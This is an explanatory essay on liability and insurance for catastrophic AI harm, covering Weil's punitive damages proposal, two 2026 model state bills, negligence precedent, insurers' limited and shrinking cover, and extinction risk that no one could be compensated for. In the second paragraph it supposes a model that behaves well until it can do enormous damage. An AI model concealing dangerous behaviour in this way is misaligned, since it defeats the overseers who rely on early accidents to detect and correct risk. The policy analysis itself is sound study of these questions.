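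The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He would also require them to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Courts can't collect damages after a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, so he would have them award punitive damages earlier, for smaller accidents that show a developer was running the same risk.

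Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of causing a minor accident with the same cause. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion. If a court added $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer would pay $1 billion on average (10% × $10 billion), and a company with $100 billion could afford the award.

This would repair much of the shortfall in liability, but only if there is a minor accident first. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might never cause one. American law is another obstacle, since the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation. An accident that did $100 million of damage would usually justify less than $1 billion in punitive damages. An earlier section put the loss from human extinction at $80 quadrillion, so even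 a one-in-a-million chance of it would require an award of $80 billion.

The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for US states in July 2026. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which could be very hard if the 12 answers really were textbook material.

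The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms too. It would treat a model as a product, and when deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider how well the developer had tested and controlled it. Two provisions put part of the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that blamed someone else's changes to the model would have to prove that those changes caused the harm. Developers would also have to keep their test results and safety records for at least six years, and if a developer couldn't produce these, the court could assume they were unfavourable.

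Neither bill requires insurance, a bond or minimum capital. The institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could cover. Victims of the worst disasters might therefore win in court but collect very little.

Kierans and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that negligence law already requires more of developers than many people assume. In a 1932 case, an American court found tugboat owners negligent because their tugs had no working radio receivers, even though most other tugs lacked them too. A court could similarly expect an AI developer to follow sensible voluntary standards, such as government guidance that recommends a plan for halting a dangerous system.

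They also suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, with a limit on liability to encourage companies to take part. The limit could easily make companies less careful. In the earlier example, a $16 billion limit would cut what the precaution is worth to the company from $100 million to $16 million. The company would then take the precaution only if the certifier insisted, so the certifier would have to do much of a regulator's job.

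### What do insurers cover now?

Frontier developers have very little insurance compared with the losses they might cause. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A year later, the reinsurer Munich Re was offering up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in its share filing that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

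Businesses that merely use AI often have some protection under ordinary insurance policies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) gives as examples general liability insurance for a self-driving car crash and employment insurance for a hiring tool that discriminates. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover fall under policies that don't mention AI.

That protection is shrinking. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes one standard form that lets insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Policies written for AI have gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer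 can't explain, an exclusion that would cover every frontier model if read strictly.

### Would an insurer judge safety better than a regulator?

Insurers have the same freedom over pay and methods as private verifiers, and they also lose their own money if they misjudge a risk. Some already run simulations to see how often an AI system makes mistakes before they agree to cover it. American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s, which is a good precedent. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

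Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately. Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1% chance of making a full claim each year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will seldom pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and one flaw makes them all claim at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. An Aon executive quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* said the industry could handle one $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims from an error by a single AI provider.

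An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. If that limit is $50 million, the precaution in the earlier example would save the insurer $50,000 on average. Even a basic outside audit costs several times that, so the insurer would be better off excluding catastrophes from coverage than studying them.

Insurers may well be better than a regulator at judging everyday risks, such as how often a customer service chatbot gives costly wrong answers. But they have little reason to look closely at catastrophic risks. If the law still required full cover, insurers could keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it. Private companies would then decide which models the public could use. They might refuse a model only because they couldn't work out a price, and its developer might have nowhere to appeal.

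### Harm that leaves nobody to compensate

An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. If a model killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or collect a forfeited bond. An insurer that considered only its own costs would charge nothing extra for extinction risk, because it would never have to pay the claim.

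A government could charge developers for that risk in advance, much as Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of a dangerous technology. But it would have to estimate the risk to set the charge, and a rich enough developer could pay and go ahead. To prevent such a harm, someone must be able to stop the model beforehand.

The Common Dreams piece therefore calls for licences as well as insurance and compensation funds. It would also make executives personally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care, and would bar the company and its insurers from paying on their behalf. That might make executives read a safety case more carefully. But their personal wealth would cover even less of the damage from a catastrophe than the company's assets would, and an executive who sincerely believes a model is safe won't expect to pay anything.
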